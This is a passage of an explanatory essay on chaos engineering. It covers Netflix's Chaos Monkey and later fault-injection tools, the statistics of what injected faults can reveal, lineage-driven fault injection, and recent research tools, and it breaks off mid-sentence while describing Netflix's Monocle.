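# Chaos engineering and deliberate fault injection, and whether they carry over to AI

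## Chaos Monkey and the case for causing failures on purpose

Chaos engineering is the practice of causing faults on purpose in a running computer system, under controlled conditions, so that its operators find the weak points before an accident exposes them. The name and the best-known tool come from Netflix, the video-streaming company. By 2010 its engineers had written Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's own servers at random while customers were using them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were using similar techniques, according to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), in which Netflix's engineers set out the method. People who work on AI safety have since tried versions of the idea on AI systems, but the failures they fear most would be unsafe to trigger at full strength.

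### Many programs on many machines

No single server has the processing power, memory or network capacity to serve Netflix's millions of subscribers, so the company divides the work among many small programs called services. One service recommends films, for example, and another records where a viewer stopped watching. Netflix runs several copies of each service, each on its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares a physical machine with others. It rents these virtual machines, called instances, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. When a customer opens the app, it sends a request to one service, which calls several others, which in turn call more. The screen fills only when those services have answered or the caller has stopped waiting.

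Some of these machines are always broken. Werner Vogels of Amazon wrote in *10 Lessons from 10 Years of Amazon Web Services* (2016) that everything fails eventually, whether a company buys the best hardware or the cheapest. Suppose, for illustration, that a server breaks down once every three years on average. A company with 10,000 servers would then have about nine breakdowns a day.

Engineers build such systems so that users do not notice when a part fails. They start with redundancy, which means running spare copies of each program so that others can do the work if one fails. A timeout limits how long one program waits for another, and a retry is a second attempt at the same request. Failover moves the work from a failed server, data centre or region to a healthy one. A fallback is a simpler response that the system serves when a component fails. For example, if Netflix's recommendation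 service is down, the customer sees a list of popular titles instead of a personalised one.

Fault and failure mean different things here. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of something wrong inside the system, and its effects may never reach a user. A server crash is a fault but not a failure if other servers take over before anyone notices. The system has failed if customers press play and nothing happens. Avižienis and colleagues would call losing the bookmark in a half-watched film a partial failure. Practitioners often speak of "injecting failures" when they mean faults.

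### Recovery code that hardly ever runs

A fallback runs only when something else has failed, so its code may sit unused for months or years. By the time it runs, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at AWS, makes this point in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* with an outage that hit Amazon's shop around 2001. The site had begun to show a delivery time beside every product. Each web server fetched these times from a cache, a store of recent answers, and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. That worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole site and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have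 removed the delivery times from the site.

Gabrielson writes that Amazon now almost never uses fallbacks, and that where it cannot avoid one, it runs the fallback as often as possible in production, the live system customers depend on. Gabrielson also concedes that simulating a cache failure beforehand would not have exposed the bug, because the damage required failures on many machines at once.

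In August 2008 a corrupted database stopped Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days. The company decided to move to the cloud, replacing a few large machines, each able to halt the business, with many small ones. Constellation Research's *The Big Cloud Lessons from Netflix's Move to Amazon Web Services* (2016) quotes Netflix's account of that decision. The move did not bring the expected gain in reliability. Casey Rosenthal, who later built Netflix's chaos engineering team, recalls in *What Chaos Engineering Is and Isn't* that rented instances vanished so often that Netflix had in effect multiplied its single points of failure. Engineers were "scrambling in the middle of the night", according to a Netflix account quoted by the IEEE Computer Society. A service with several copies should survive the loss of one, but only if its programmers wrote it to do so, and nobody could be sure which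 services would survive.

In *The Netflix Simian Army* (2011), Yury Izrailevsky and Ariel Tseitlin of Netflix argue for deliberate faults by analogy with a flat tyre. A driver may carry a spare without knowing whether it holds air, whether the tools are in the boot, or how to change a tyre. One way to find out is to puncture a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon and practise changing it. This would be slow and expensive with a real car, but in the cloud it costs almost nothing, and software can cause the failures automatically. The analogy depends on the assumptions that a puncture in the driveway is the same as one on the motorway and that it hurts nobody.

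### What Chaos Monkey does

Netflix's tool for causing failures on purpose is Chaos Monkey. The name evokes a wild monkey loose in a data centre with a weapon. Netflix had mentioned the tool publicly by December 2010, when a short blog post, *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly*, quoted the company's John Ciancutti on it.

Chaos Monkey works on groups of identical instances, which Amazon's software keeps at a set size. *The Antifragile Organization* (Tseitlin, 2013) describes a version that first looks up which services are running and their owners' chosen settings. Once an hour, it randomly decides whether each group will lose an instance. If so, it picks one at random and terminates it through Amazon's ordinary controls, even if that instance is serving customers. Amazon's software should then detect the loss and start an identical replacement while the remaining instances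 carry the traffic.

Chaos Monkey 2.0, covered in InfoQ's *Chaos Monkey 2.0 Runs via Spinnaker* (2016), makes its draw once per working day instead. According to Netflix's documentation, the owner of a service sets μ, the average number of working days between terminations, and each weekday the program flips a weighted coin for every group, with probability p = 1/μ of a termination. If the coin comes up heads, the termination happens at a random moment between 9am and 3pm. The chance that the next termination falls on the nth working day is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p, and the average wait is 1/p days. The default in Netflix's *Configuring behavior via Spinnaker* is two days, which makes the coin fair, and no group can lose more than one instance a day. A team that chooses μ = 5 will lose a machine about once a week on average, but it has an 11% chance of going two working weeks without a termination,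 so it cannot plan around the next one.

Netflix deliberately runs Chaos Monkey during office hours, since the same faults will eventually happen without it, perhaps at three in the morning. As Bennett and Tseitlin (2012) explained when Netflix released the program's source code, most services should keep running when an instance disappears, but some will not, and Netflix wants people at their desks when that happens.

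When a service does not recover, the engineers on hand restore it and then remove the cause, if possible by automating the recovery. At Netflix the people who write a service also operate it, so the team that introduced the weakness does this work. The IEEE Computer Society quotes a Netflix account of one such case. Somebody had manually patched a server that synchronized some of the company's DNS settings (DNS translates web addresses into machine addresses). Chaos Monkey terminated the server, Amazon started a replacement without the patches, and an incident followed. A team whose service cannot yet survive losing a server may opt out, but Netflix reviews the exemptions and encourages teams to opt back in. Netflix also introduces each new tool of this kind gradually, first in a test environment, then for some months with teams that volunteer, and finally with every team that has not opted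 out.

Bennett and Tseitlin reported that Chaos Monkey terminated more than 65,000 instances in the year before July 2012. Most of the terminations went unnoticed, but some kept revealing surprises, which the engineers fixed. The figure is of limited use because it combines live and test environments and comes without a count of the surprises. Better evidence that the program achieved something is that, by the time Basiri and colleagues wrote, every engineer at Netflix had come to routinely design services to withstand the loss of an instance. This claim also comes from Netflix, but it is what one would expect, since a programmer who knows that a machine will vanish this week writes a different program from one who thinks it might vanish some day.

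### Slow servers, lost data centres, lost regions

A server that responds slowly or wrongly is harder to detect and survive than a dead one, which software can replace. Netflix therefore built Latency Monkey, which delays messages between services. Chaos Gorilla disables an availability zone, Amazon's term for a data centre isolated from its neighbours, by either cutting the zone's external connections or terminating every instance in it. Chaos Kong does the same to a region, which contains several zones. Netflix called these tools, together with some housekeeping programs such as one that looks for unused resources, the Simian Army.

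Netflix admitted in its 2011 announcement that much of the Simian Army "remains an aspiration". Two years later, Tseitlin wrote that staff still ran Chaos Gorilla by hand because the system for rebalancing traffic afterwards was unfinished, and that taking a region offline was still a goal. Hochstein (2018) recalled in the slides *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he joined the company. Latency Monkey had proved "too dangerous". Netflix went on to build a more selective tool, Failure Injection Testing, which can make requests to one service fail only for chosen users.

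Netflix started Chaos Kong after an AWS fault on Christmas Eve 2012 cut off its customers, and by the time of Basiri and colleagues' article the exercise ran about once a month. Netflix cannot switch off a region that Amazon's other customers share, so engineers simulate the loss by redirecting Netflix's traffic to other regions. The exercise therefore tests the failover, but not the other effects a collapsing region might have on the systems around it.

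### The published principles

Early in 2015 Netflix assigned Rosenthal to form a chaos engineering team, which first had to define the term. The team defined chaos engineering as experimenting on a distributed system (one spread over many machines) to build confidence that the system can withstand turbulent conditions in production. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the online statement that followed, describes an experiment much as a scientist would.

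The engineer first defines the steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is behaving normally. Netflix uses stream starts per second (SPS), the number of customers each second who press play and get a video. SPS follows a regular daily pattern, so engineers compare it with the same hour a week earlier. A measure such as processor load would be worse because it can jump without affecting customers.

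The engineer then forms a hypothesis, usually that the steady state will survive a particular fault. Basiri and colleagues take the bookmark service as an example. The engineer splits a small percentage of users into two groups and makes every request to the bookmark service fail for one of them. If the service is as unimportant as its designers believe, both groups will start videos at about the same rate. If the rates differ noticeably, the engineer has found a weakness. Chaos Monkey has no comparison group, so it is closer to an ongoing drill than to an experiment in this sense.

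The faults should resemble real events, and engineers choose them by weighing how common and damaging each event is against how hard it is to stage. Servers fail often and are easy to switch off, while regional outages are rare but harmful enough to justify a difficult exercise. Under the principles, engineers should also run experiments in production, and automate them because results become outdated as the system changes. Netflix engineers, for example, change code and settings hundreds of times a day. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform that Netflix later built to generate and run such experiments automatically.

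The 2017 article listed those four principles, and by the 2019 revision the online statement had a fifth, to minimise the blast radius, meaning the users and systems that an experiment can harm if it goes wrong. The Netflix team's book, O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, explains why with the example of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which began with a resilience exercise, a test of backup power for the reactor's coolant pumps. *Chaos engineering* advises starting with a few test devices and then moving to a small share of real traffic spread across all servers. Next, engineers send the chosen users' requests to particular machines, so that faults concentrate there as they would in a large outage. They expose all users only after these stages. At each stage someone must be able to stop the experiment at once, and preferably software does so automatically. Netflix engineers have had to halt some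 experiments that were meant for a small percentage of users but spread further through cascading faults.

The name "chaos engineering" tends to obscure another rule in the O'Reilly book: "only induce events that you expect to be able to handle". Chaos engineering is for checking a well-founded belief that the system will cope, so an engineer who already believes it will break should fix it before experimenting.

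### Why not test a copy?

Programmers mostly test software by stating in advance what a piece of code should produce from a given input and checking that it does. Rosenthal and his co-authors argue that this only confirms or refutes properties somebody has already thought of, while an experiment can reveal new ones. Their book gives an invented example based on real events. A customer's phone regains its signal and sends several hundred queued requests at once, all of which reach the same server. The server protects itself by answering from its cache, which takes so little work that the software that adjusts the number of machines classifies it as idle and shuts it down. Its requests move to other servers, which are shut down for the same reason. Customers see poorer pages and reload them, which adds to the load, until the entire app stops. Each component followed a sensible rule and could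 have passed all its own tests.

Tests and experiments are less distinct than this suggests. "SPS will hold when bookmarks fail" is also a statement fixed in advance, and an automated experiment that checks it every week does much the same job as an ordinary test of whether old behaviour still works. Programmers call such a test a "regression test", and Rosenthal even uses the term "regression experiment".

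The argument for experimenting on the live system is stronger. Netflix cannot build a full copy of its system, and Basiri and colleagues hold that even a company that could would miss some faults if it tested only on the copy. A test database does not hold the real data, and simulated customers behave more predictably than real ones. The live system also depends on outside services that no copy includes, and people change it throughout the day. Some faults appear only when these conditions combine. For example, a service returns a momentary error, a cache stores it by mistake, and every later customer who makes the same request gets the error.

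How far other companies accept this is uncertain. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that discussed running experiments in production, but engineers may run them without writing about it.

The Netflix engineers do not expect anyone to feed false readings to the sensors of a self-driving car with unsuspecting passengers inside. Where live experiments are ruled out, they advise getting as close to production as possible. When engineers at medical companies object that lives are at stake, they reply that the same is true of clinical trials. That reply depends heavily on keeping the blast radius small. A trial can begin with a few volunteers and a low dose, and the doctors can stop it.

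## Theory: what injected faults can and cannot reveal

An injected fault exposes a defect only if it makes the defective code run, the code then misbehaves, and someone is measuring what goes wrong. Recovery code rarely runs in ordinary use, so injecting faults should reveal defects there that would otherwise stay hidden. How useful this is depends on how often defective recovery code causes serious failures, which is known fairly well for one family of software.

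### Errors that the software had noticed

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. These programs store or process data across many machines and are designed to survive the loss of some of them. Two researchers independently investigated each failure using the bug report, logs, source code and eventual fix, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures. The team classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their access or their data.

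In 44 of those 48 cases (92%), the software detected and signalled an error that need not have been serious, but the code for handling it was wrong. In one MapReduce case, a programmer had written a log message and the comment "TODO" where the recovery code belonged. A cluster of 4,000 machines went down when another component restarted, which rarely happened. Only 25% of the milder failures involved mishandled errors.

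Yuan and colleagues judge that simple testing would have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, a reader could have seen the mistake without knowing the system, because the error-handling code was empty, only wrote to the log, contained a note to finish it later, or shut down the whole cluster in response to a very broad class of errors. In another 23%, the reader would have needed to know the system, but the code was so wrong that it would have failed the first time a test ran it. A further 34% were hard cases, in which the programmers had not foreseen the situation.

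These figures are good evidence for running recovery code on purpose, but weaker evidence for doing it by breaking parts of a large live system. Of the 198 failures, 98% could occur on three machines or fewer, and a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code, could reproduce 77%. Hadoop's developers already had a tool for injecting errors, and the failures in the sample are probably the ones it missed. Most failures needed more than one event, usually in a particular order. For example, one HDFS failure required a user to upload a file and then add to it, and an operator to connect another machine afterwards. A tester who injects a fault will miss such a failure if the system has not first reached the right unusual state.

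Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from each piece of error-handling code, by working out what would make it run and writing that test. They also wrote a program, Aspirator, that looks for the obvious mistakes. It found 121 new bugs in nine widely used systems, and five empty error handlers in its own code. Some developers were grateful, but one replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

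The 92% figure does not measure how likely a randomly chosen fault is to reveal a problem, because the researchers started from failures and so left out the many errors that these programs handled correctly. Configuration mistakes are probably under-represented too, because users tend to discuss them in forums that the researchers did not study. Bugs are also easier to call "easily detectable" after someone has found them.

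### Counting the combinations

Redundancy makes the search harder. A system with spare copies and fallbacks should survive most single faults, so its remaining weaknesses tend to appear only when several faults happen at once, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 100 components, there are 100 ways to break one and 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 ways to break two, since the order does not matter. In general, there are N! / (k! × (N − k)!) ways to choose k components out of N. The table assumes one experiment a minute, day and night.

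| Components broken at once | Possible sets | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | under 2 hours |
| 2 | 4,950 | 3.4 days |
| 3 | 161,700 | 16 weeks |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 7.5 years |
| 7 | about 16 billion | about 30,000 years |

If any number of a system's 100 components may fail together, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or roughly 1 followed by 30 zeros. This count includes only whether each component is working or broken, so it leaves out slow components, wrong answers and the order of events.

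Choosing faults at random does not avoid the need for many trials. If each independent trial has a chance p of exposing a given weakness, the chance of finding it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a system has 100 components, and therefore 4,950 pairs, of which exactly one is fatal. If each trial breaks a random pair, 300 trials have about a 6% chance of finding the fatal one. A 95% chance takes nearly 15,000 trials, about three times as many as testing every pair once, because random draws repeat pairs.

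A tester could improve the odds of hitting the fatal pair by breaking more components at once. Ten random components out of 100 include the pair about 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.02% for two random components. But any system fails if enough of it is broken, so most of the resulting failures would have nothing to do with the pair, and on a live system each one would affect customers.

### What a clean record is worth

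The same formula shows how much confidence a run of successful drills justifies. Suppose a system has survived all n drills a company has run. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that record is the p that gives a clean run only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

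After 300 clean drills, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A system that fails one drill in a hundred would still pass 300 in a row about one time in twenty. The company would need 30,000 drills without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. At one drill per working day, that would take more than a century, although a large company can run many in a day.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the system does not change between them, and that they take place under the same conditions as real trouble. Real systems break all three assumptions. Netflix's system changes throughout the day, so the last drill does not test quite the same system as the first. Terminating 300 identical servers in the same service does not amount to 300 independent trials either. In the sample that Yuan and colleagues studied, 74% of failures were certain to occur once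 the right events had happened in the right order. With failures like these, running a harmless sequence 300 times reveals almost nothing more than running it once.

The mismatch between drill conditions and real outages is probably a worse problem. Chaos Monkey removes machines from a group one at a time, but in the Amazon outage of about 2001, many caches failed almost together. When drills resemble one another, the true upper bound on the failure rate is higher than 3/n, and however many are run, they provide no evidence about conditions they never sample. The rule is most useful as a limit on optimism, because even if every assumption holds, a few hundred clean drills are compatible with a failure rate that most businesses would find alarming.

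### Working backwards from success

Engineers can study a system, guess where it is weak and break it there instead of choosing faults at random. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Peter Alvaro, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Tymon object that this depends on a few expensive specialists whose understanding of the system stays in their heads. They believe that software can copy how these specialists reason. To find out what could stop a request from succeeding, an engineer should look at why it succeeded, and then remove every reason at once. Alvaro and his colleagues call their automated version lineage-driven fault injection, after the "lineage" of a result, which is the record of all the steps and data that produced it.

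Alvaro and Andrus explain the method with a small example in *Monkeys in Lab Coats*. To save a record, a program broadcasts it twice, in case one message is lost, and each broadcast goes to two servers, A and B. The record is saved, and the method starts from that success.

The software first traces why the record is safe and finds four supports. Server A has the record from broadcast 1 and again from broadcast 2, and so does server B. To lose the record, a set of faults must break all four. The support "A has it from broadcast 1" breaks if A crashes or if broadcast 1 is lost, and the others work the same way. Writing each possible fault by its name, the condition for losing the record is:

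(A or 1) and (A or 2) and (B or 1) and (B or 2)

A standard program for solving logical formulas then finds the smallest sets of faults that make this true. It narrows the 15 possible sets of the four faults to two, crashing both servers or losing both broadcasts. No single fault is worth injecting, and neither is a mixed pair such as crashing A and losing broadcast 1, because B would still have the record from broadcast 2.

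Next the software injects one of the two, say the loss of both broadcasts. If the record disappears, the engineers have found a weakness. Suppose instead that the program receives no confirmation and broadcasts a third time. The record survives, and the new trace contains two supports that the old one lacked. The software adds "(A or 3) and (B or 3)" to the formula and solves it again. Losing only broadcasts 1 and 2 is no longer enough, so the software won't test that combination again. Each experiment either finds a weakness or rules out some future experiments. The search ends when no untested set of faults remains within a limit that the engineers choose. They need a limit because enough faults, such as the loss of both servers, will always destroy the record.

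### The trial at Netflix

In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016), Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues describe adapting the method to Netflix's live system. The prototype worked only on programs written in a special research language, and Netflix had too many programs to rewrite. But Netflix already recorded which services had handled each request, so the team used those records as a rough lineage. The records contained no fallbacks, which run only when something fails, so the software had to discover them by injecting faults and seeing which services ran instead.

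The team also could not repeat a customer's request exactly, because the system would have changed in the meantime. They treated all requests that used the same set of services as repeats of one another, and trained a classifier to predict the set from details such as the type of device. They judged whether a request had succeeded from reports sent by customers' devices, because some services returned the standard code for "OK" along with an error. Some of the injected faults also disabled the reporting, so the team counted a missing report as a failure. Each experiment affected several requests, and the team recorded a bug only if more than 75% of them failed.

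The main test was the request that starts the Netflix app and loads the first list of videos. It involves about 100 services, which gives the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations mentioned above. In one early experiment, the software disabled a cache that held the list. The customer noticed nothing, because other services rebuilt the list. From then on, the software disabled that cache only together with at least one of the services that had replaced it. It exhausted the possibilities after just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical weaknesses that could have stopped customers from watching anything. Several required a combination of faults.

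This is a strong result for 200 experiments, and random trials would have been very unlikely to find the combinations. But a company would want to know how many weaknesses Netflix's engineers would have found by choosing 200 experiments themselves. Alvaro and colleagues do not report that, and they call their results preliminary. A year later, Alvaro and Tymon still put the number of critical bugs the method had found at Netflix at 11. Hochstein reported in 2018 that Netflix's later automatic platform had found vulnerabilities, but that the team's heuristics limited the design of the experiments and people still had to interpret the results.

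Another weakness of the method is that it assumes a support which has worked once will work again under the same faults. Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge that this ignores differences in timing, but it also ignores load. Amazon's main database was an adequate fallback for the caches until every web server needed it at once. A search run on a small share of requests would have recorded the database as a sound support and removed the cache from its list of single points of failure. Similarly, an experiment on a few requests at Netflix could show that other services could compile the list without the cache, but not that they could do so for every customer at once.

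### Faster searches and better timing

Recent work has kept Alvaro's basic idea and addressed its practical limits. One is the time needed to solve the formula, which grows as engineers improve a system by adding independent fallbacks. If a request can succeed in four independent ways, each using 30 services, a tester must break one service in each path to stop it, and there are 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 ways to do that. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *FastFI* that a general-purpose solver needed almost two days for a formula of this size.

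FastFI uses a solver built for such formulas. It starts with single faults and moves on to larger sets only after it runs out of smaller ones, up to a maximum the tester chooses. On four demonstration applications (an online boutique, a hotel-booking site, a sock shop and a railway ticket service), it cut the total time for fault injection by 76% on average compared with the best earlier methods. It also ranks the calls between services by how much the system would gain from making each one more robust.

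In a preliminary trial, Tan and colleagues searched one request in the railway application with a fixed limit on the number of faults in a set. With a limit of two, the search found nothing in 361 injections. With a limit of three, it found 15 damaging sets in 3,620 injections, and with a limit of four, it found the same 15 in 27,873. The application ran three copies of its services, and the request made 15 calls. In the other applications, which ran four copies, the damaging sets appeared only at a limit of four, and there were again as many of them as calls in the request. This suggests that each set was the loss of every copy of one necessary service, which an engineer could have predicted without any experiment. The trial shows that too low a limit misses damaging sets and too high a limit wastes injections, but it is poor evidence that such searches find faults engineers wouldn't expect.

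*SequenceFI*, by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), is about the timing of faults. If a payment service fails before it charges a customer's card, the shop can safely try again, but if the service charges the card and its reply is then lost, a second attempt may charge the customer twice. Both faults occur in the same service, and a tool that can choose only the service and the type of fault may never produce the dangerous one. SequenceFI places a small program beside each service to monitor its incoming and outgoing messages, and it injects the fault only after specified messages have passed.

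Timing adds still more possibilities. A request with 25 calls has 100 moments when a message leaves or arrives. If each experiment breaks one call and uses three of those moments as conditions for the fault, there are 25 × 161,700, or about four million, possible experiments. SequenceFI avoids most of them by comparing recordings of normal requests to find which earlier messages distinguish the intended moment from similar ones.

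Tan and colleagues tested it on nine scenarios in the same four applications, with 50 trials of each. All 450 faults struck at the intended moment, compared with 56% for the better of two simpler tools. In a separate test, the program found a working set of timing conditions on the first attempt every time, while two randomised methods needed an average of 23 and 726 attempts. The researchers chose the scenarios themselves, so these results measure how reliably the tool can produce a dangerous situation that somebody has described, not how often it would discover a new one. Some experiments did expose real weaknesses in the demonstration applications, where a customer who tried again after an unclear result could cause a duplicate transaction.

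Language models can take over the work that these tools leave to people. ChaosEater, which researchers at the Japanese telecoms company NTT published in 2025, uses a language model to define the steady state, choose the faults, write and run the experiment, and change the system's configuration if the system fails the test. Its developers tried it on a very small web server and on the same sock shop. In both, it found a component with no backup and changed the configuration to run more copies. Chaos Monkey would have exposed the same weakness, so the benefit at that stage was that nobody had to design the experiment. Models have improved so much since then that two small cases from 2025 are weak evidence of what a current one would find.

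### Faults that nobody listed

All these methods search a list of services, messages or kinds of fault, and a better search does not add anything to the list. Alvaro and Tymon reply that engineers do not need to list everything that can go wrong, because different faults may look the same to a program waiting for an answer. Whether a machine dies, a cable is cut or a disk fills up, the result is an error, a corrupted response or a delay that may last forever. They argue that unit tests can cover errors and corrupted responses, and they conjecture that injecting only delays at the boundaries between components would deal with most of the remaining bugs in recovery code.

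This is a good answer to the worry about causes, and it probably holds for the majority of bugs, as they say. It works less well when the content of a message is wrong. In one of the hard cases that Yuan and colleagues describe, a single computer with faulty memory was reading files from HDFS. It misread nearly every block of data as corrupt and reported each copy in turn to the central server. The server accepted the reports without checking and marked sound data as permanently lost for every user. The reports were on time and in the proper form, but they were false. "Corrupted response" covers this case in a sense, but to inject it a tester must first imagine a computer that is wrong about almost everything it reads, which the programmers had failed to do. Yuan and colleagues don't suggest a way to find bugs of this kind, which caused about a third of the catastrophic failures.

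Hidden connections cause a similar problem. Tan and colleagues cite a calculation by the delivery company DoorDash. If each of two paths works 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. If both depend on the same database, losing it stops both and the calculation no longer holds. Lineage-driven fault injection will catch this when the database appears in the traces. It will wrongly treat the paths as independent when the traces leave out the shared part, such as a power supply or a network setting. Other shared parts are well known but seem too large to lose. Facebook, for example, had never rehearsed losing its entire backbone network before that happened in a 2021 outage.

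The list does grow, mostly after accidents. Cloud computing brought faults that earlier research on reliable systems had not modelled, such as hardware that slows down without stopping, and overloads that continue after their cause has gone. Engineers can inject these faults now that they know about them. *Efficient Reproduction of Fault-Induced Failures in Distributed Systems with Feedback-Driven Fault Injection* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search for the injected fault that reproduces a particular failure, so that programmers can find the bug behind it. The method needs a failure that has already happened to real users.

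## Controlled experiments on live users at Netflix

Netflix's Failure Injection Testing (FIT) could make a service fail for a single customer's account or for a tenth of all traffic. Hochstein, who worked on the company's fault-injection tools, said in the 2018 talk that it was hard to choose the right amount. Injecting too many failures caused customers needless trouble, but injecting too few left engineers unable to tell whether there was a weakness, because some problems appear only when many calls fail. Engineers also had to work out whether an experiment had harmed customers. The number of people starting videos rises and falls all day, so a small dip during an experiment may have nothing to do with it.

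Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) runs each experiment as a randomised trial. One random group of users gets the fault, another does not, and both use Netflix at the same time. If a popular series comes out during the experiment, or part of Amazon's network slows down, both groups are affected about equally, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the fault. A team of one to four engineers built the platform in about three years. Basiri and colleagues, who were on that team, describe it in *Automating chaos experiments in production*.

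### One percent of users lose their bookmarks

Their main example is the bookmark experiment, which checks that people can still start videos when the bookmark service fails. On a web page, an engineer enters the fault, failed calls to the bookmark service, and the service to observe, the API service. The API service handles requests from customers' apps and calls the bookmark service on their behalf. In the example, it runs on 180 servers, and the engineer chooses to expose 1% of users to the fault.

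ChAP first rents new machines and sets up two small copies of the API service, one for the control group and one for the treatment group. Netflix calls the treatment copy the "canary". Each copy is about 1% of the service's normal size of 180 servers, which rounds up to two servers. ChAP copies the service's current settings before the new servers start, so that they behave like the old ones.

Every request from a customer's device enters Netflix through a program called Zuul. Zuul picks 1% of active users at random for the treatment group and another 1% for the control group, then attaches labels to all their requests. One label routes each request to its group's servers, and treatment requests carry a second label that marks calls to the bookmark service for failure. The labels stay with the request as it passes between services. FIT works through the shared code that Netflix's programs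 use to call one another. When that code finds the fault label, it returns an error instead of calling the bookmark service. The bookmark service keeps running, so everyone else still has bookmarks.

During the experiment, ChAP receives a count of successful and failed video starts and downloads in each group once a second. The counts come from a separate monitoring program because Netflix's ordinary measurements aren't reliable until they are about five minutes old. When the experiment ends, ChAP stops the labelling and shuts down both sets of servers. Kayenta, a program Netflix also uses to judge new versions of its software, then tests whether the groups differed by more than chance would explain. It compares video starts and the health of the two sets of servers, such as their speed, error rate and processor load.

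Putting the treatment users on separate servers makes the experiment more realistic. If they were spread over all 180 servers, only a few of each server's calls would fail, and the server would probably cope. Two servers carrying 1% of users have about 0.5% each, close to the 0.56% that an ordinary server carries. Every call these two servers make to the bookmark service fails, as it would in a real outage.

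The rest of the system is still shared, however, so ChAP can miss the same load problems as Alvaro's method. A fallback may cope with 1% of users but not with all of them. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017), an early description of ChAP, gives an example. Service A normally calls B, which calls C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors, B's fallback fails, and A calls C directly, which adds to the overload. Basiri and colleagues hoped that ChAP would find such problems before they caused outages. An experiment on 1% of users could reveal that A calls C directly, but it would rarely add enough load to bring C down.

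### Stopping in time

Like Chaos Monkey, ChAP runs experiments only during working hours, which for ChAP are 9am to 5pm on weekdays. Concurrent experiments may together affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any of the three regions Netflix uses. No experiment may run during a failover, because the redirected traffic would make ChAP's assumptions about how many requests a region receives wrong. ChAP also ends an experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers. Haley Tucker, a member of the team, described another safeguard on *Break Things on Purpose*, a podcast from Gremlin, which sells fault-injection tools. Anyone at Netflix can press a button that stops every experiment, so that nobody spends an outage debating whether an experiment caused it.

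These limits matter more because ChAP keeps users in the same group for the whole experiment. When Netflix tries new software on a few servers in the usual way, a customer whose request fails will probably reach an ordinary server on the next attempt, which protects the customer but makes the problem harder to see. ChAP sends the second attempt to the same small set of servers, so the failures accumulate. Tucker acknowledged in *A Sticky Situation*, a talk posted in 2021, that this strategy is riskier for the user. But it let ChAP typically stop a harmful experiment within two or three minutes, while the usual trials of new software took about 20.

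A program that stops experiments automatically must distinguish harm from chance, which is harder when it checks constantly. A standard significance test set at 5% raises a false alarm in one out of twenty harmless trials if it is run once. Repeating the test after every new observation gives it thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 trials in which the two groups did not differ, and checked after each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the 100 trials. Kayenta uses the test that raised false alarms in 57, and Netflix's developers had been applying it repeatedly to catch problems early.

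Lindon and colleagues built a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check to keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole trial below 5%. It raised none in the simulation. By their formulas, this stricter standard makes the margin of error after 5,000 observations about twice as wide as it would be for a single check, and narrowing it to the same width takes roughly four times as much data. This hardly matters for large effects. In data from a real software release, the test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped several devices from playing videos, whereas the older method would have needed half an hour or more. But Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer to reach a result when data arrive slowly, as they do for a rarely used device.

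The automatic stop that Basiri and colleagues describe was cruder than Kayenta's check. Error counts fluctuated so much that the team had to substantially raise the threshold for triggering a stop. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets real harm continue for longer.

Stopping an experiment also does not necessarily undo its effects. A Netflix customer whose video fails to start can usually press play again a few minutes later and lose nothing else. In *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems*, Adedeji argues that payment systems violate the usual assumptions that an experiment stops cleanly and that engineers can know its blast radius in advance. In one of Adedeji's cases, repeated retries multiplied the load on a database by 2.4.

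### How Monocle chooses an experiment

Netflix first left its engineers to design their own experiments. Few teams did so regularly, even after the ChAP team simplified the web page and advised likely users in person. The ChAP team therefore wrote Monocle, a program that generates and runs experiments automatically.

Monocle gathers information about each service's dependencies, meaning the calls it makes to other services. It finds out how often each call happens, how long the caller waits, how many times it retries and whether it has a fallback. Many of these calls go through Hystrix, a Netflix library that wraps a call in a timeout and a fallback. Monocle then gives each dependency a criticality score by multiplying four numbers:

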